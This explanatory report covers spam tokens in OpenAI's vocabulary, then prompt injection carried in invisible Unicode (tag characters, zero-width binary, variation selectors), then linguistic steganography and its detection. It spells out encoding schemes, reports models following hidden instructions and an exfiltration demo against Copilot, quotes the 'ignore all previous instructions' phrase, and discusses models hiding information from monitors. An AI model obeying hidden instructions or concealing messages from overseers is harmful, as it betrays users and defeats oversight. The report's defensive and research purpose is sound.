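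It is uncertain whether GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 still have the lottery tokens. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as "a new pre-train", in a remark quoted in *GPT 6*, and a company can most easily change its vocabulary when it pretrains a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices per token but does not name the vocabulary. Outsiders could test each model by sending it one of the long slogans and checking how many tokens OpenAI charges for.

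### Estimating a phrase's frequency from its token number

Tokenizers usually number their entries in the order they create them. Byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pair first, so frequent strings tend to get low numbers. Zhang and colleagues use these numbers to estimate how often a phrase occurred in text that OpenAI has never published.

The derivation starts from Zipf's law, an observed regularity of language in which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. If a token's number i stands in for its rank, its frequency F is roughly c/i for some constant c. Taking logarithms gives log F ≈ log c − log i, so plotting log F against log i gives roughly a straight line.

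The estimate takes four steps.

1. Train a tokenizer on a public collection of text and count how often each token occurs.
2. Plot the logarithm of each count against the logarithm of the token's number. Real text produces a band of points instead of a perfect line.
3. Fit three lines to the band, one near the bottom, one through the middle and one near the top. Each has the form F(i) = eᵃ × iᵇ, with its own values of a and b.
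4. Insert the number of a GPT-4o token. The outer lines give a range for its frequency, and the middle line gives a single estimate.

The fitting method is quantile regression, which finds the line with the lowest total penalty. A point at distance u above the line adds a penalty of τ × u, and a point at the same distance below adds (1 − τ) × u. With τ = 0.5, the two penalties are equal, so about half the points end up on each side. With τ = 0.999, a point above the line adds 999 times the penalty of one equally far below, so almost every point ends up beneath the line. Setting τ to 0.01 produces the lower line.

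The researchers also use the merging procedure to derive limits on how often a string occurs. A string can't occur more often than any of its parts, or less often than a longer string that contains it. In the toy text of "at", "hat" and "that", "hat" occurs nine times (counting those inside "that"), which is no more than "h" (nine) or "at" (twelve) and no less than "that" (four). The limits apply to a string's total count, including occurrences that the tokenizer has merged into longer tokens.

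To turn frequencies into a share of the text, they multiply each token's estimated frequency F by its size S in bytes (three per Chinese character):

share = (sum of F × S over polluted tokens) / (sum of F × S over all Chinese tokens)

### How well the estimate works

The researchers tested the method on four public collections, the Pile, C4, Dolma and Roots. They mixed Chinese web pages into each at 10%, fitted the lines on one mixture and checked whether the true frequencies in another fell between the outer lines. In most cases, at least 96% did. When lines fitted on a different collection were applied to Dolma, only 60% to 69% did. This is a fairly easy test, because the outer lines are meant to enclose nearly all the points and every mixture contained the same Chinese pages.

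In a second test, the method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text in mC4 was polluted. The researchers found 2.14% when they checked the tokens in the text itself, so the estimate was about 46% too high. The breakdown by type of pollution was less reliable than the total.

Zhang and colleagues chose an adult performer's name that is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Three shorter pieces of the name are also tokens and seem to come only from it. They used the formula to estimate that the name makes up 0.000085% of the text. They then measured the name's share of the text on pages that mention it, using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimate that such pages make up about 0.5% of the text. When they mixed such pages into the Pile at 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer, the name became token 181,497. The three pieces also got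 numbers close to GPT-4o's, while other proportions gave clearly different numbers.

The 0.5% estimate is consistent with the vocabulary if OpenAI's text resembled the Pile, but it also depends on how often the pages repeat the name. The two published percentages imply that the name makes up about 0.017% of the pages' text. If the pages OpenAI collected repeated it twice as often, the estimate would halve. It's also unclear what the 0.5% is a share of. The paper's introduction refers to GPT-4o's Chinese training text, which matches the formula, but the abstract refers to its training data in general, and the Pile is mostly English.

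A more basic assumption is that the tokenizer and the model learned from the same text. Token numbers reflect only the tokenizer's text. If OpenAI filtered out the spam after building the tokenizer but before training GPT-4o, the vocabulary would be the same.

The paper's most striking comparison is that the name occurs about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello". This difference seems to result from the formula. The greeting is token 188,633, only 1.4% higher than the name's token number, so their estimated frequencies should be almost the same. But the formula multiplies frequency by length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, which alone gives a factor of 2.5.

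### What the gpt-oss embeddings show

The release of gpt-oss let outsiders examine trained embeddings for this vocabulary. In September 2025, an independent researcher measured the length of every input embedding and found about 936 that were very short, with lengths around 2. Most belonged to reserved markers and to bytes that don't occur in valid UTF-8, so unused tokens in gpt-oss probably have embeddings of about this length. Another of the short embeddings belonged to a five-byte string that seems to be damaged text. Its first two bytes spell 境 in GBK, an older Chinese encoding, and the other three spell 门 in UTF-8. Together, the characters mean "border gate".

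The spam tokens had long embeddings. The embedding of 彩娱乐彩票, a string of lottery and entertainment words, had a length of 207.7, and that of 天天好彩票 had a length of 206.6. The longest among English tokens was " accordingly", at 246.7, and some words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, were also above 200. Weight decay should have shrunk the spam tokens' embeddings if the tokens had never occurred in training, so their length suggests that they did occur.

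A reader objected that many factors affect an embedding's length. The argument also assumes that OpenAI applied weight decay to the embeddings, which remains unconfirmed, and that gpt-oss has separate input and output tables. Figures in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) support the second assumption. Miyashita used singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into separate directions and gives each one a strength, called its singular value. The largest singular value of gpt-oss-120B's output table is 21.76. No row can be longer than its table's largest singular value, so embeddings of length 200 must come from a different table.

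The independent researcher also tested three versions of GPT-5 and the two gpt-oss models on the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings. Each model had to translate each token and name its language four times. Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary, always answered correctly. In the 49 published rows, GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 tokens and never right for 19. It always recognised 彩票开户 ("open a lottery account"), but none of the five models ever recognised 天天中彩票能 or 彩娱乐彩票, even though the latter has a long embedding.

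A correct translation is good evidence that the token appeared in the model's training data, because the model's input doesn't include the token's spelling. A wrong translation is weaker evidence that the token was absent, because it may have appeared only a few times, or only in lists of spam that give no clue to its meaning. Researchers can test more deliberately whether a text was used for training by planting strings in it.

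A correct translation also doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model on gambling or pornography sites, since the same phrases occur in spam posted to the code-sharing site GitHub and in lists of words for moderators to block. The researcher compared each token's number of GitHub search hits with its number of correct answers and found a Spearman correlation of 0.448. This statistic is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. The moderate correlation is compatible with GitHub as a source, but a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too.

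### Too little exposure and too much

The output embeddings of gpt-oss-120B give a different picture from the input embeddings. Miyashita scored each token by adding up its contributions to all the directions in the output table:

score = s₁|u₁| + s₂|u₂| + … + sₙ|uₙ|

Here s is the strength of a direction and u is the token's position along it. The average score was 9.95, with a standard deviation of 2.94. Miyashita treated tokens scoring below 4.07, two standard deviations under the average, as possible glitch tokens. There were 9,819 of them, or 4.88% of the vocabulary. A dense group of lottery phrases scored about 0.87, slightly above the empty reserved entries at 0.63.

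The score can't be smaller than the length of the output embedding, so these phrases have output embeddings no longer than about 0.87. The phrases come from the same families as several tokens that the models couldn't translate, including the "every day" slogans. If they had been frequent in training, the model would have predicted them often, and their output embeddings should look less like those of unused tokens. The output scores and failed translations fit better with the phrases being rare in training, although this doesn't explain their long input embeddings.

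Miyashita reports the opposite problem in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Several of the 30 strongest directions in its output table contain words that Miyashita considers unfit to publish. These words were present both before and after post-training. Miyashita attributes this to over-representation, in which words appear so often in pretraining that they shape the table. Too much exposure may make a token too easy for the model to produce, whereas too little may leave it without a usable meaning.

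The evidence for over-representation is weaker. Miyashita did not compare the directions with word counts from the training data, and the paper withholds its list of words, so readers can't check it. In the groups containing these words, the tokens' embeddings were also not very similar. Still, the comparison with gpt-oss is a reason not to judge a model by its vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues found 48 polluted long tokens in Qwen2.5's vocabulary and 773 in the vocabulary gpt-oss uses, but Miyashita found no comparable words in the 30 strongest directions of gpt-oss.

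## Invisible Unicode characters that carry readable instructions

Invisible Unicode characters can carry a whole sentence that a model can read but a person cannot see. This is the reverse of the lottery slogans in OpenAI's vocabulary, which a Chinese reader understands but GPT-4o often fails to interpret. Anyone who can add text to a web page, an email or a shared document can use invisible characters to plant instructions for a model that processes it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model receives the instructions in the same stream of text as its user's request and may follow them.

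### Three ways to write the letter A

The three main methods all use numbers from ASCII, an older standard that numbers basic characters from 0 to 127. Unicode kept these numbers, so "A" is 65 in both, or 41 in hexadecimal.

**Tag characters** are invisible counterparts of ASCII characters. Adding hexadecimal E0000 to an ASCII character's number gives its tag character, so "A" becomes U+E0041 and "B" becomes U+E0042. In binary, E0041 is 11100000000001000001, which has 20 digits. UTF-8's four-byte pattern has room for 21, so the encoder adds a leading zero and splits the digits into 011, 100000, 000001 and 000001. Adding the pattern's fixed bits gives the bytes 11110011 10100000 10000001 10000001, or F3 A0 81 81 in hexadecimal.

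**Zero-width characters** can encode text as binary digits. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, used the zero-width space for 0 and the zero-width non-joiner for 1. The letter "A" is 01000001, so it takes eight invisible characters, and the 12 characters of "Reply VIOLET" take 96. The method works with any two invisible characters. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* uses two invisible mathematical operators and shows that the method can encode Chinese characters and emoji as well as ASCII.

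Each **variation selector** can stand for a whole byte, because Unicode has 256 of them and a byte has 256 possible values. The first 16 selectors begin at U+FE00 and the other 240 at U+E0100. In the usual scheme, the first selector stands for byte 0, the second for byte 1, and so on. Byte 65 is therefore U+E0131, which is 49 places after U+E0100.

| Method | The letter "A" | Bytes in UTF-8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
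| Ordinary text | U+0041 | 1 |
| Tag characters | U+E0041 | 4 |
| Zero-width binary | eight characters | 24 |
| Variation selectors | U+E0131 | 4 |

Models can often read tag characters directly, but they usually have to decode messages hidden with the other two methods step by step or by running a program. This is probably because tag characters correspond to ordinary letters in a regular way. All the tag letters begin with the bytes F3 A0 81, and only the last byte changes, in alphabetical order (81 for "A", 82 for "B", 83 for "C"). A model that has learned this pattern can treat the tag letters as another way of writing the alphabet.

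Cisco relays a simpler explanation, that the tokenizer splits each tag character into a tag and the original letter. But the tag character's bytes don't include the letter's byte: "A" is byte 41, and its tag character ends in byte 81. The model must therefore have learned the connection between them. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* suggests that tag characters occurred in training data, but does not test this.

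### From a demonstration to vendors' fixes

On 11 January 2024, the security researcher Riley Goodside posted text with an instruction hidden in tag characters. When pasted into ChatGPT, the text made the chatbot create an image with DALL-E. Another user soon found that Grok, the chatbot on Twitter, was vulnerable too.

Within days, Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, released a tool that converts ordinary text to tag characters and back. He also showed that a model can write tag characters in its replies, so it can pass on information without its user noticing. In August 2024, he applied this to Microsoft Copilot. Planted instructions could lead the assistant to hide personal information in a link as invisible characters, and a user who clicked the link would send that information to the attacker.

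Microsoft has since addressed the problem, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot could have been hacked by some very low-tech methods*. A few other vendors added fixes to their APIs, the interfaces that programs use to access a model.

### Reverse CAPTCHA

An ordinary CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve and machines can't. Graves's test does the opposite, using text that a machine can read and a person can't see. It consists of 30 trivia questions, each with a correct answer and a hidden instruction to give a different one. Graves wrote the instructions in either zero-width binary or tag characters and varied how much help the model received:

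- no hint that the question contained anything hidden;
- a statement in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) that certain code points were present and encoded an instruction;
- the complete rules for decoding them;
- the complete rules, with a more aggressive hidden message that began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions.

Two encodings and four levels of help made eight conditions, and a ninth, the control, had no hidden text. Together they gave 270 test cases. Graves ran each case at least three times on two OpenAI models and three Anthropic models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 outputs. An output counted as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one.

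In the table, the tool columns combine both encodings, and the encoding columns combine the runs with and without tools. Both sets of columns combine the four levels of help.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Cohen's h | Zero-width binary | Tag characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 1.37 | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 1.07 | 18.2% | 43.3% |
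| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 1.16 | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.18 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 0.87 | 20.6% | 0.1% |

Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The formula gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 0% to 10% has an h of 0.64, compared with 0.20 for a rise from 45% to 55%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two terms are about 1.55 and 0.18. Their difference, h, is about 1.37, which is above the 0.8 that by convention counts as a large effect.

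Tools help because a short program can decode the hidden text by subtracting E0000 from each tag character's code point or collecting the zero-width characters into groups of eight. Graves found such programs in many of the compliant responses.

Tools alone had little effect. Without a hint, the models complied in at most 1.1% of tests without tools and 0% to 11% with them. With tools and either of the first two hints, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters, and GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those in zero-width binary. For one model and encoding, the decoding rules raised compliance by 95 percentage points.

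These high rates show what a model can decode when someone tells it to look for hidden text. An attacker who controls only a web page can't write the system prompt, so the results without hints are closer to that attacker's chances of success. An attacker might do better against a multi-agent system, where outsiders can supply some of the tool descriptions.

Graves concludes that OpenAI's models comply more often with instructions encoded in zero-width binary, and Anthropic's with those encoded in tag characters. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4 differ sharply in this way, but Claude Haiku 4.5 complied slightly more often with zero-width binary, and GPT-4o-mini rarely complied with either. Graves suspects that differences in the tokenizers or training data are the cause. A filter that removes tag characters before they reach GPT-5.2 would also produce that model's result, since no program can decode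 characters that the model never received.

The aggressive wording seemed to reduce compliance in Claude Opus 4, from 32.0% to 23.9%, and in GPT-5.2, from 11.8% to 6.1%. In Claude Sonnet 4, compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6%. However, the aggressive messages always came with the full decoding rules, while the figures for the milder ones include tests with less help or none. The extra help could explain Sonnet's increase, and it makes the decreases in the other two models more convincing because they occurred despite it.

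### Higher compliance in tests without hints

Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, found that several models follow instructions written in tag characters without any hint. To help teachers recognise homework that a student had pasted into a chatbot, they added an invisible instruction to four assignments. It asked the model to open with a reminder about honest work and close with a fixed phrase. Each model received each assignment three times.

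In tests up to 31 July 2026, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the largest Qwen3 model produced the phrase every time. GPT-4 models also produced it, but the latest GPT-5 models never did. Aiersilan and colleagues infer that OpenAI now removes tag characters from ChatGPT's input. Google has said it does not consider the channel a security issue and has no plans to remove it from Gemini.

The high rating for Claude 3 to Claude 4 seems to contradict Graves, who found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 almost never followed hidden instructions without hints or tools, but the tasks were different. Graves's hidden instruction conflicted with the visible question, so the model had to answer incorrectly to comply. The homework instruction only required an addition to an otherwise normal reply. Aiersilan and colleagues also used the public chat products, which may have had tools, and based their ratings partly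 on other people's reports.

A model can receive invisible characters without following the instruction they carry. Qwen2.5-72B received the instruction but did not follow it in any of twelve trials. Llama 3 never followed it either, which Aiersilan and colleagues attribute to its tokenizer losing the characters. That explanation is doubtful, because Llama 3's vocabulary includes GPT-4's byte-level entries and can represent any character.

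On 5 August 2026, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each complied in all six trials. The researchers then put visible warnings around the assignment, such as an instruction to ignore any commands inside it or to treat it only as data, and the phrase appeared in only 4 of 51 trials. A visible request for an answer with no reminder or closing line was less effective. Gemini 3.6 Flash followed it every time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the invisible instruction instead in all six trials, and Grok 4.5 did so in five of six.

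Unlike all of these, Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained hidden characters, summarised the instruction and explained that it had not carried it out. For a user who pasted the text in good faith, this is more useful than a silent filter, which leaves the user unaware that somebody tampered with the page.

### Glassworm and a phishing campaign

Criminals also use invisible characters, though the largest documented campaigns did not target language models. In April 2026, MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, added an entry for invisible Unicode. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026) mentions prompt injection as a possible use, but its only example of an actual attack is Glassworm, a malicious program that spreads through software development tools.

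Glassworm is malware that hides its code from the people who review it. An infected file contains a string that looks empty but is full of invisible characters. A few lines of visible code turn those characters back into bytes and run them as a program. According to SecurityWeek's *Supply Chain Attack Targets VS Code Extensions With ‘GlassWorm’ Malware*, the attackers designed the program to steal login details for software repositories and take money from 49 cryptocurrency extensions.

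Makari (2026), in *Glassworm Is Back*, traces the technique to malicious packages that the security company Aikido found in March 2025 on npm, a library of JavaScript code. It later appeared in extensions for code editors and then on GitHub. Between 3 and 9 March 2026, the attackers compromised a new group of GitHub repositories. A search found at least 151 of these repositories, but their owners or GitHub had already deleted many others. The malicious code came with believable small changes, such as bug fixes and new version numbers, and Makari suspects the attackers used AI to write them.

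The code that Makari reproduces decodes hidden characters in the ranges U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF. These are variation selectors, although both MITRE and Makari describe the hidden characters as private-use characters. A scanner that checks only the private-use ranges would miss these characters.

Microsoft (2026) found tag characters in a large phishing campaign while looking for hidden instructions in email. The messages advertised business loans, and the senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding", so recipients saw a normal word but a filter searching for "funding" found no match. On weekdays in February 2026, the campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million such messages. The sample Microsoft examined contained no instructions to an AI system. More than 99% of the messages also triggered defences that did not rely on detecting tag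 characters, so the trick seems to have helped the senders little against Microsoft's filters.

### Invisible text in training data

Graves and Aiersilan and colleagues measured what happens when a model reads invisible text as input. Whether training on such text changes a model is a separate question. Cisco suggested in its account of Goodside's demonstration that attackers might use tag characters to hide backdoors in training data, but it offered no experiment.

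The best evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a small collection of text. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), Li, Eichler and colleagues inserted random sequences of invisible characters into documents as ownership marks. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 documents, 40 of which contained the same sequence. When the researchers gave a model the first part of the sequence, it produced the rest in 28% to 88% of tests, depending on the model and the type of text. In more than 100,000 tests with sequences absent from the training data, no model produced the rest.

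So a model can learn invisible strings from a fairly small number of documents. But the sequences were meaningless, and the models learned to continue them, which is different from learning to obey a command. Li and colleagues do not claim that the result extends to pretraining, where a few dozen documents would be a far smaller share of the text. No published experiment seems to have measured how readable instructions in invisible characters affect a model's behaviour when they are included in its pretraining data.

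Results from one generation of models may not apply to the next. *BadNL* (2020) proposed 24 zero-width characters as backdoor triggers for the text-processing models of the time. A zero-width character inside a word caused the tokenizer to replace the whole word with a marker for unknown words. A byte-level tokenizer needs no such marker, so a current model would receive the character itself.

### Scanning for code points

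Invisible characters are easy for a program to find because each one has a code point. A scanner compares every code point in the text with a list of ranges and reports or removes the matches. The range for tag characters is U+E0000 to U+E007F. The scanner can also subtract hexadecimal E0000 from each tag character's code point and display the hidden message.

Microsoft's first scanner matched every message with a character in this range, so it raised false alarms over the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. The Welsh flag, for example, consists of a black flag emoji, five tag characters that spell "gbwls", and a sixth that marks the end. After Microsoft excluded these flags, most of the remaining matches came from email security systems and from researchers testing the technique. The scanner still matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next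 day, when the phishing campaign adopted tag characters.

Cisco suggests a rule that raises an alarm only after more than ten matches. One flag has six tag characters and doesn't trigger the alarm, but a message with two of these flags has twelve and causes a false alarm. A hidden sentence will almost always exceed the limit, but the phishing emails might not, because a single tag character is enough to split a word. The right threshold depends on whether the scanner is meant to detect hidden sentences or altered words.

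Zero-width characters and variation selectors are harder to judge, since Persian text and many emoji contain them legitimately. Graves recommends searching for the patterns that an encoding produces instead of banning whole categories. Long runs of these characters are one such pattern. Another appears when two invisible characters stand for 0 and 1 in eight-digit binary. The code for every ASCII character begins with 0, so the same invisible character appears at positions 1, 9, 17 and so on. This repetition reveals the encoding and shows which character stands for 0.

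Microsoft advises removing or standardising invisible characters before a filter looks for keywords and before an AI assistant receives the text. Embrace The Red recommends filtering the model's replies as well, because a model can also write hidden text. For program code, MITRE recommends looking for files that have an unusually high proportion of invisible characters and then decode and run something. This combination distinguishes Glassworm from a file with a few emoji.

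## Messages hidden in ordinary-looking text and how well they can be detected

A scanner that detects invisible characters can't find a message carried by the choice of ordinary words. Suppose two people agree that "begin" stands for 0 and "start" for 1. Either word fits in "Begin by reading the manual", so the choice between them can carry one bit, and every character in the sentence is normal.

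Synonym swaps like this one edit an existing cover text, which usually has only a few suitable places to hide data. Generating a new text with a language model provides far more. At each step, the sender uses the message's bits to choose the next word from those with a high probability under the model. The receiver runs the same model on the same prompt, works out which words were available at each step, and converts the sender's choices back into bits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 methods for hiding messages in text and 60 for detecting them. Most of the methods that generate new text can use a large language model, but only five of the listed detection methods can use one.

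### How a word carries bits

Suppose the model has written "The morning was" and considers three next words. The table shows two ways of assigning bits to them.

| Next word | Model's probability | Exact code | Resulting probability | One-bit code | Resulting probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cold | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| wet | 1/4 | 10 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| warm | 1/4 | 11 | 1/4 | none | 0 |

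With the exact code, the sender writes the word whose code matches the next bits of the message. If the message begins 110, the sender writes "warm", whose code is 11, and the remaining 0 helps choose the next word. No code is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where one ends. If the message's bits are random, 0 comes up half the time, and 10 and 11 a quarter of the time each, so the words appear exactly as often as they would without a message. Each word carries an average of 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

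This works only if the message looks random, since a long run of zeros would produce "cold" every time. Senders therefore encrypt or compress the message first.

The one-bit code carries less, and it changes the text. "Wet" becomes twice as common as it should be, and "warm" never appears.

### Cachin's measure of security

In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed judging a hiding method by the difference between two probability distributions, one for innocent text and one for message-bearing text. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If C(w) is the probability of a word in innocent text and S(w) its probability in message-bearing text, the divergence is

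D(S‖C) = sum over all words w of S(w) × log₂(S(w) / C(w))

*Shifting-Merging* (2025) defines perfect security as a divergence of zero. The exact code achieves this because S(w) equals C(w) for every word and the logarithm of 1 is 0. With the one-bit code, "cold" contributes nothing, "wet" contributes 1/2 × log₂(2) = 0.5, and "warm" drops out because it has probability zero, so the divergence is 0.5 bits per word.

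A detector can accumulate this difference by adding up log₂(S(w)/C(w)) for each word, which is 0 for "cold" and 1 for "wet". After 20 such choices, a message-bearing text totals about 10 bits, which makes it roughly 1,000 (2¹⁰) times more probable under the one-bit code than under normal writing. Innocent text is even easier to recognise, because it has a 99.7% chance of containing at least one "warm" in 20 choices, and a single "warm" rules out the one-bit code.

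Real probabilities are rarely exact halves and quarters. If the three words had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the codes 0, 10 and 11 would still produce them at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a divergence of about 0.13 bit per word. Arithmetic coding reduces this divergence by treating the whole message as one binary fraction between 0 and 1. It gives each word a section as wide as its probability, so the sections here run from 0 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. A message beginning 1011 lies between 0.6875 and 0.75, so the sender writes the second word. The sender then divides that word's section among the candidates for the next word, and repeats this until the section is narrow enough for the receiver to recover the message.

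Yan and colleagues list four methods that keep the model's distribution unchanged at every step. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) instead puts the message in the seed, the number that starts the model's random choices.

### What perfect security covers

If the divergence between message-bearing and innocent texts is zero, the two have the same distribution, and no test of the text alone can do better than guessing, however much computing power it uses. Practical schemes usually give a slightly weaker guarantee, because they use a generator to expand a short secret key into a long series of random-looking numbers. Detecting the message is then as hard as telling those numbers from truly random ones, which no known efficient method can do if the generator is good.

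The guarantee compares the text with what the same model would have written without a message. A reader who expects a person's writing may still notice that a machine wrote it. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, separate the two problems with an inequality:

d(real text, message-bearing text) ≤ d(real text, model text) + d(model text, message-bearing text)

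Here d is the total variation distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ. A hiding method controls only the last term. The first term depends on how closely the model's output matches the text that normally appears in that place.

Detecting hidden messages also requires knowing what innocent text looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is not feasible when a model may be hiding information in its own reasoning, because no reference distribution of innocent reasoning exists.

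Evidence from outside the text can still expose a perfect scheme. Investigators may find the key on the sender's computer, or examine the model. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) studies models fine-tuned to hide secrets in their output. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, to recover the secret. The probes were up to 33% more accurate on the fine-tuned models than on the originals. Probing requires access to the model's internals, which someone who has only found a suspicious web page doesn't have.

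### When the receiver gets different tokens

A hidden message can be undetectable but still unreadable to the receiver. The sender's model chooses tokens, but the receiver gets only the text, which their tokenizer may split into different tokens. In one of Yan and Murawaki's examples, the sender produces " no" and "body", but the receiver's tokenizer turns the text into the single token " nobody", so the receiver decodes a token that the sender never chose.

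The damage from a token mismatch usually spreads, because the receiver computes the next word's probabilities from the wrong tokens and loses track of which bits come next. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *ReTokSync* that fewer than 1% of tokens trigger a mismatch, but that a single mismatch can ruin everything after it. Yan and Murawaki generated 1,000 texts for each model and length and counted how many had at least one mismatch at the end.

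| Tokens in the text | Llama-2-7b (English) | Swallow-7b (Japanese) | Qwen2.5-7b (Chinese) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

In tests with random 128-bit hidden messages, the receiver failed to recover about 10% of them in English, 5% in Japanese and 7% in Chinese. The English figures are partly due to the setup, since many of Llama-2's lasting mismatches came from markers for the beginning or end of a document, which the program dropped when it converted the tokens to text.

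In Chinese and Japanese, many mismatches come from partial characters. A model may write the three bytes of a Chinese character as two tokens. After the first token, the character is incomplete, so converting the tokens to text and back gives different tokens. The next token supplies the missing bytes, and the tokens usually match again. Of the tokens that caused a mismatch when the model wrote them, 82% in the Japanese model and 88% in the Chinese model no longer caused one at the end of the text, compared with 9% in Llama-2.

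Partial characters therefore explain many brief mismatches, but not all the lost messages. Whole characters can cause lasting mismatches. For 医生态度 ("the doctor's attitude"), Qwen2.5 generated the tokens 医生 ("doctor") and 态度 ("attitude"), but its tokenizer split the finished text into 医, 生态 ("ecology") and 度.

Jiang (2026), in *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, used newer models and found a larger gap between languages. Without protection against mismatches, 23 of 600 English texts decoded wrongly, compared with 67 Chinese and 72 Japanese texts. Each language had a different model, so the language may not be the only cause. In 82% of these failures, decoding finished normally but gave the wrong bits, so a receiver without a separate check would not have noticed.

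### Repairs and their cost

Partial characters also make it harder to prevent mismatches without distorting the token distribution. Yan and Murawaki's stepwise verification tests each candidate token and removes it if the receiver's tokenizer would split the text differently. This makes decoding reliable, but every removal changes the distribution. In Jiang's Chinese tests, 77% to 89% of the removed candidates ended inside a character, although most such mismatches would have disappeared one or two tokens later. Removing them increased the divergence about tenfold.

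SyncPool, an earlier method, avoids this distortion. It groups candidates that begin alike, then uses the message to select a group and the shared key to select a candidate within it. However, thousands of Chinese characters begin with the byte E5, so a token for that byte alone puts them all in one group. In English, a token for a bare space has the same effect on almost every word. With the full vocabulary, SyncPool used only 42% of the available capacity in Chinese, 34% in Japanese and 13% in English.

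In Jiang's coin projection, the message determines more of the choice. Suppose the candidates are " week" (0.3), " weekend" (0.1) and " month" (0.6). If the sender writes " week" followed by "end", the text looks the same as " weekend". To prevent this confusion, both sides use the key to compute the same weighted coin flip between the two similar candidates, which have a total probability of 0.4. Three times out of four, the flip removes " weekend" and gives " week" the full 0.4, and otherwise it does the reverse. The message then determines whether the sender writes the remaining candidate or " month". On average, " week" has a probability of 3/4 × 0.4 = 0.3 and " weekend" 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.1, as in the model. The receiver knows which candidate was removed, so the text has only one reading.

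In Jiang's main comparison, the receiver decoded all 1,800 of these texts correctly. The coins use up 7% to 9% of the capacity because the message does not affect them. Jiang proves that no scheme can lose less capacity if it preserves the distribution exactly, never fails with any model, and runs the model only on the tokens the sender has actually written.

ReTokSync allows a few errors instead. The sender retokenizes the text after every token and, if the result differs, continues from the point the receiver would have reached. A mismatch then damages only a few bits. Wang and colleagues report that the receiver extracts more than 99.7% of the message correctly, and all of it if the sender sends corrections through a second channel. In Jiang's tests of the method, 4% to 16% of texts contained wrong bits before correction. Jiang also notes that the output matches that of a model that retokenizes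 its own text before every step, which models don't normally do.

Rounding can expose a sender even when the mathematics is exact. If a program stores probabilities with too few digits, some very unlikely tokens can never appear. Jiang reports that Cao, Wang and Hu detected two established methods in 2026 by checking whether such tokens were missing. The sender and receiver also need nearly identical calculations, and Yan and colleagues list small differences between computers as an open problem.

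### What trained detectors find

Developers who don't know the scheme can't compute the divergence directly, so they have to train a detector on examples. Many recent detectors start with BERT, a small language model that turns a text into numbers representing its content. Developers then fine-tune it on texts with and without hidden messages.

Yan and Murawaki trained a BERT detector for each language on four hiding methods and tested it on new texts from the same methods. The detectors identified 60% to 98% of these texts, depending on the language, the method and the number of bits per token. All the test texts contained hidden messages, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

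The most distorting method was usually the easiest to detect. In English, at two to three bits per token, the detector found 93.6% of the texts from a method that deletes every candidate that is a prefix of another, and 76.6% of those from stepwise verification. It also found 85.3% of SyncPool's texts, although SyncPool preserves the distribution of the candidates it receives. The sender had limited those candidates to the model's most likely tokens, so the detector may have recognised that restriction rather than the message.

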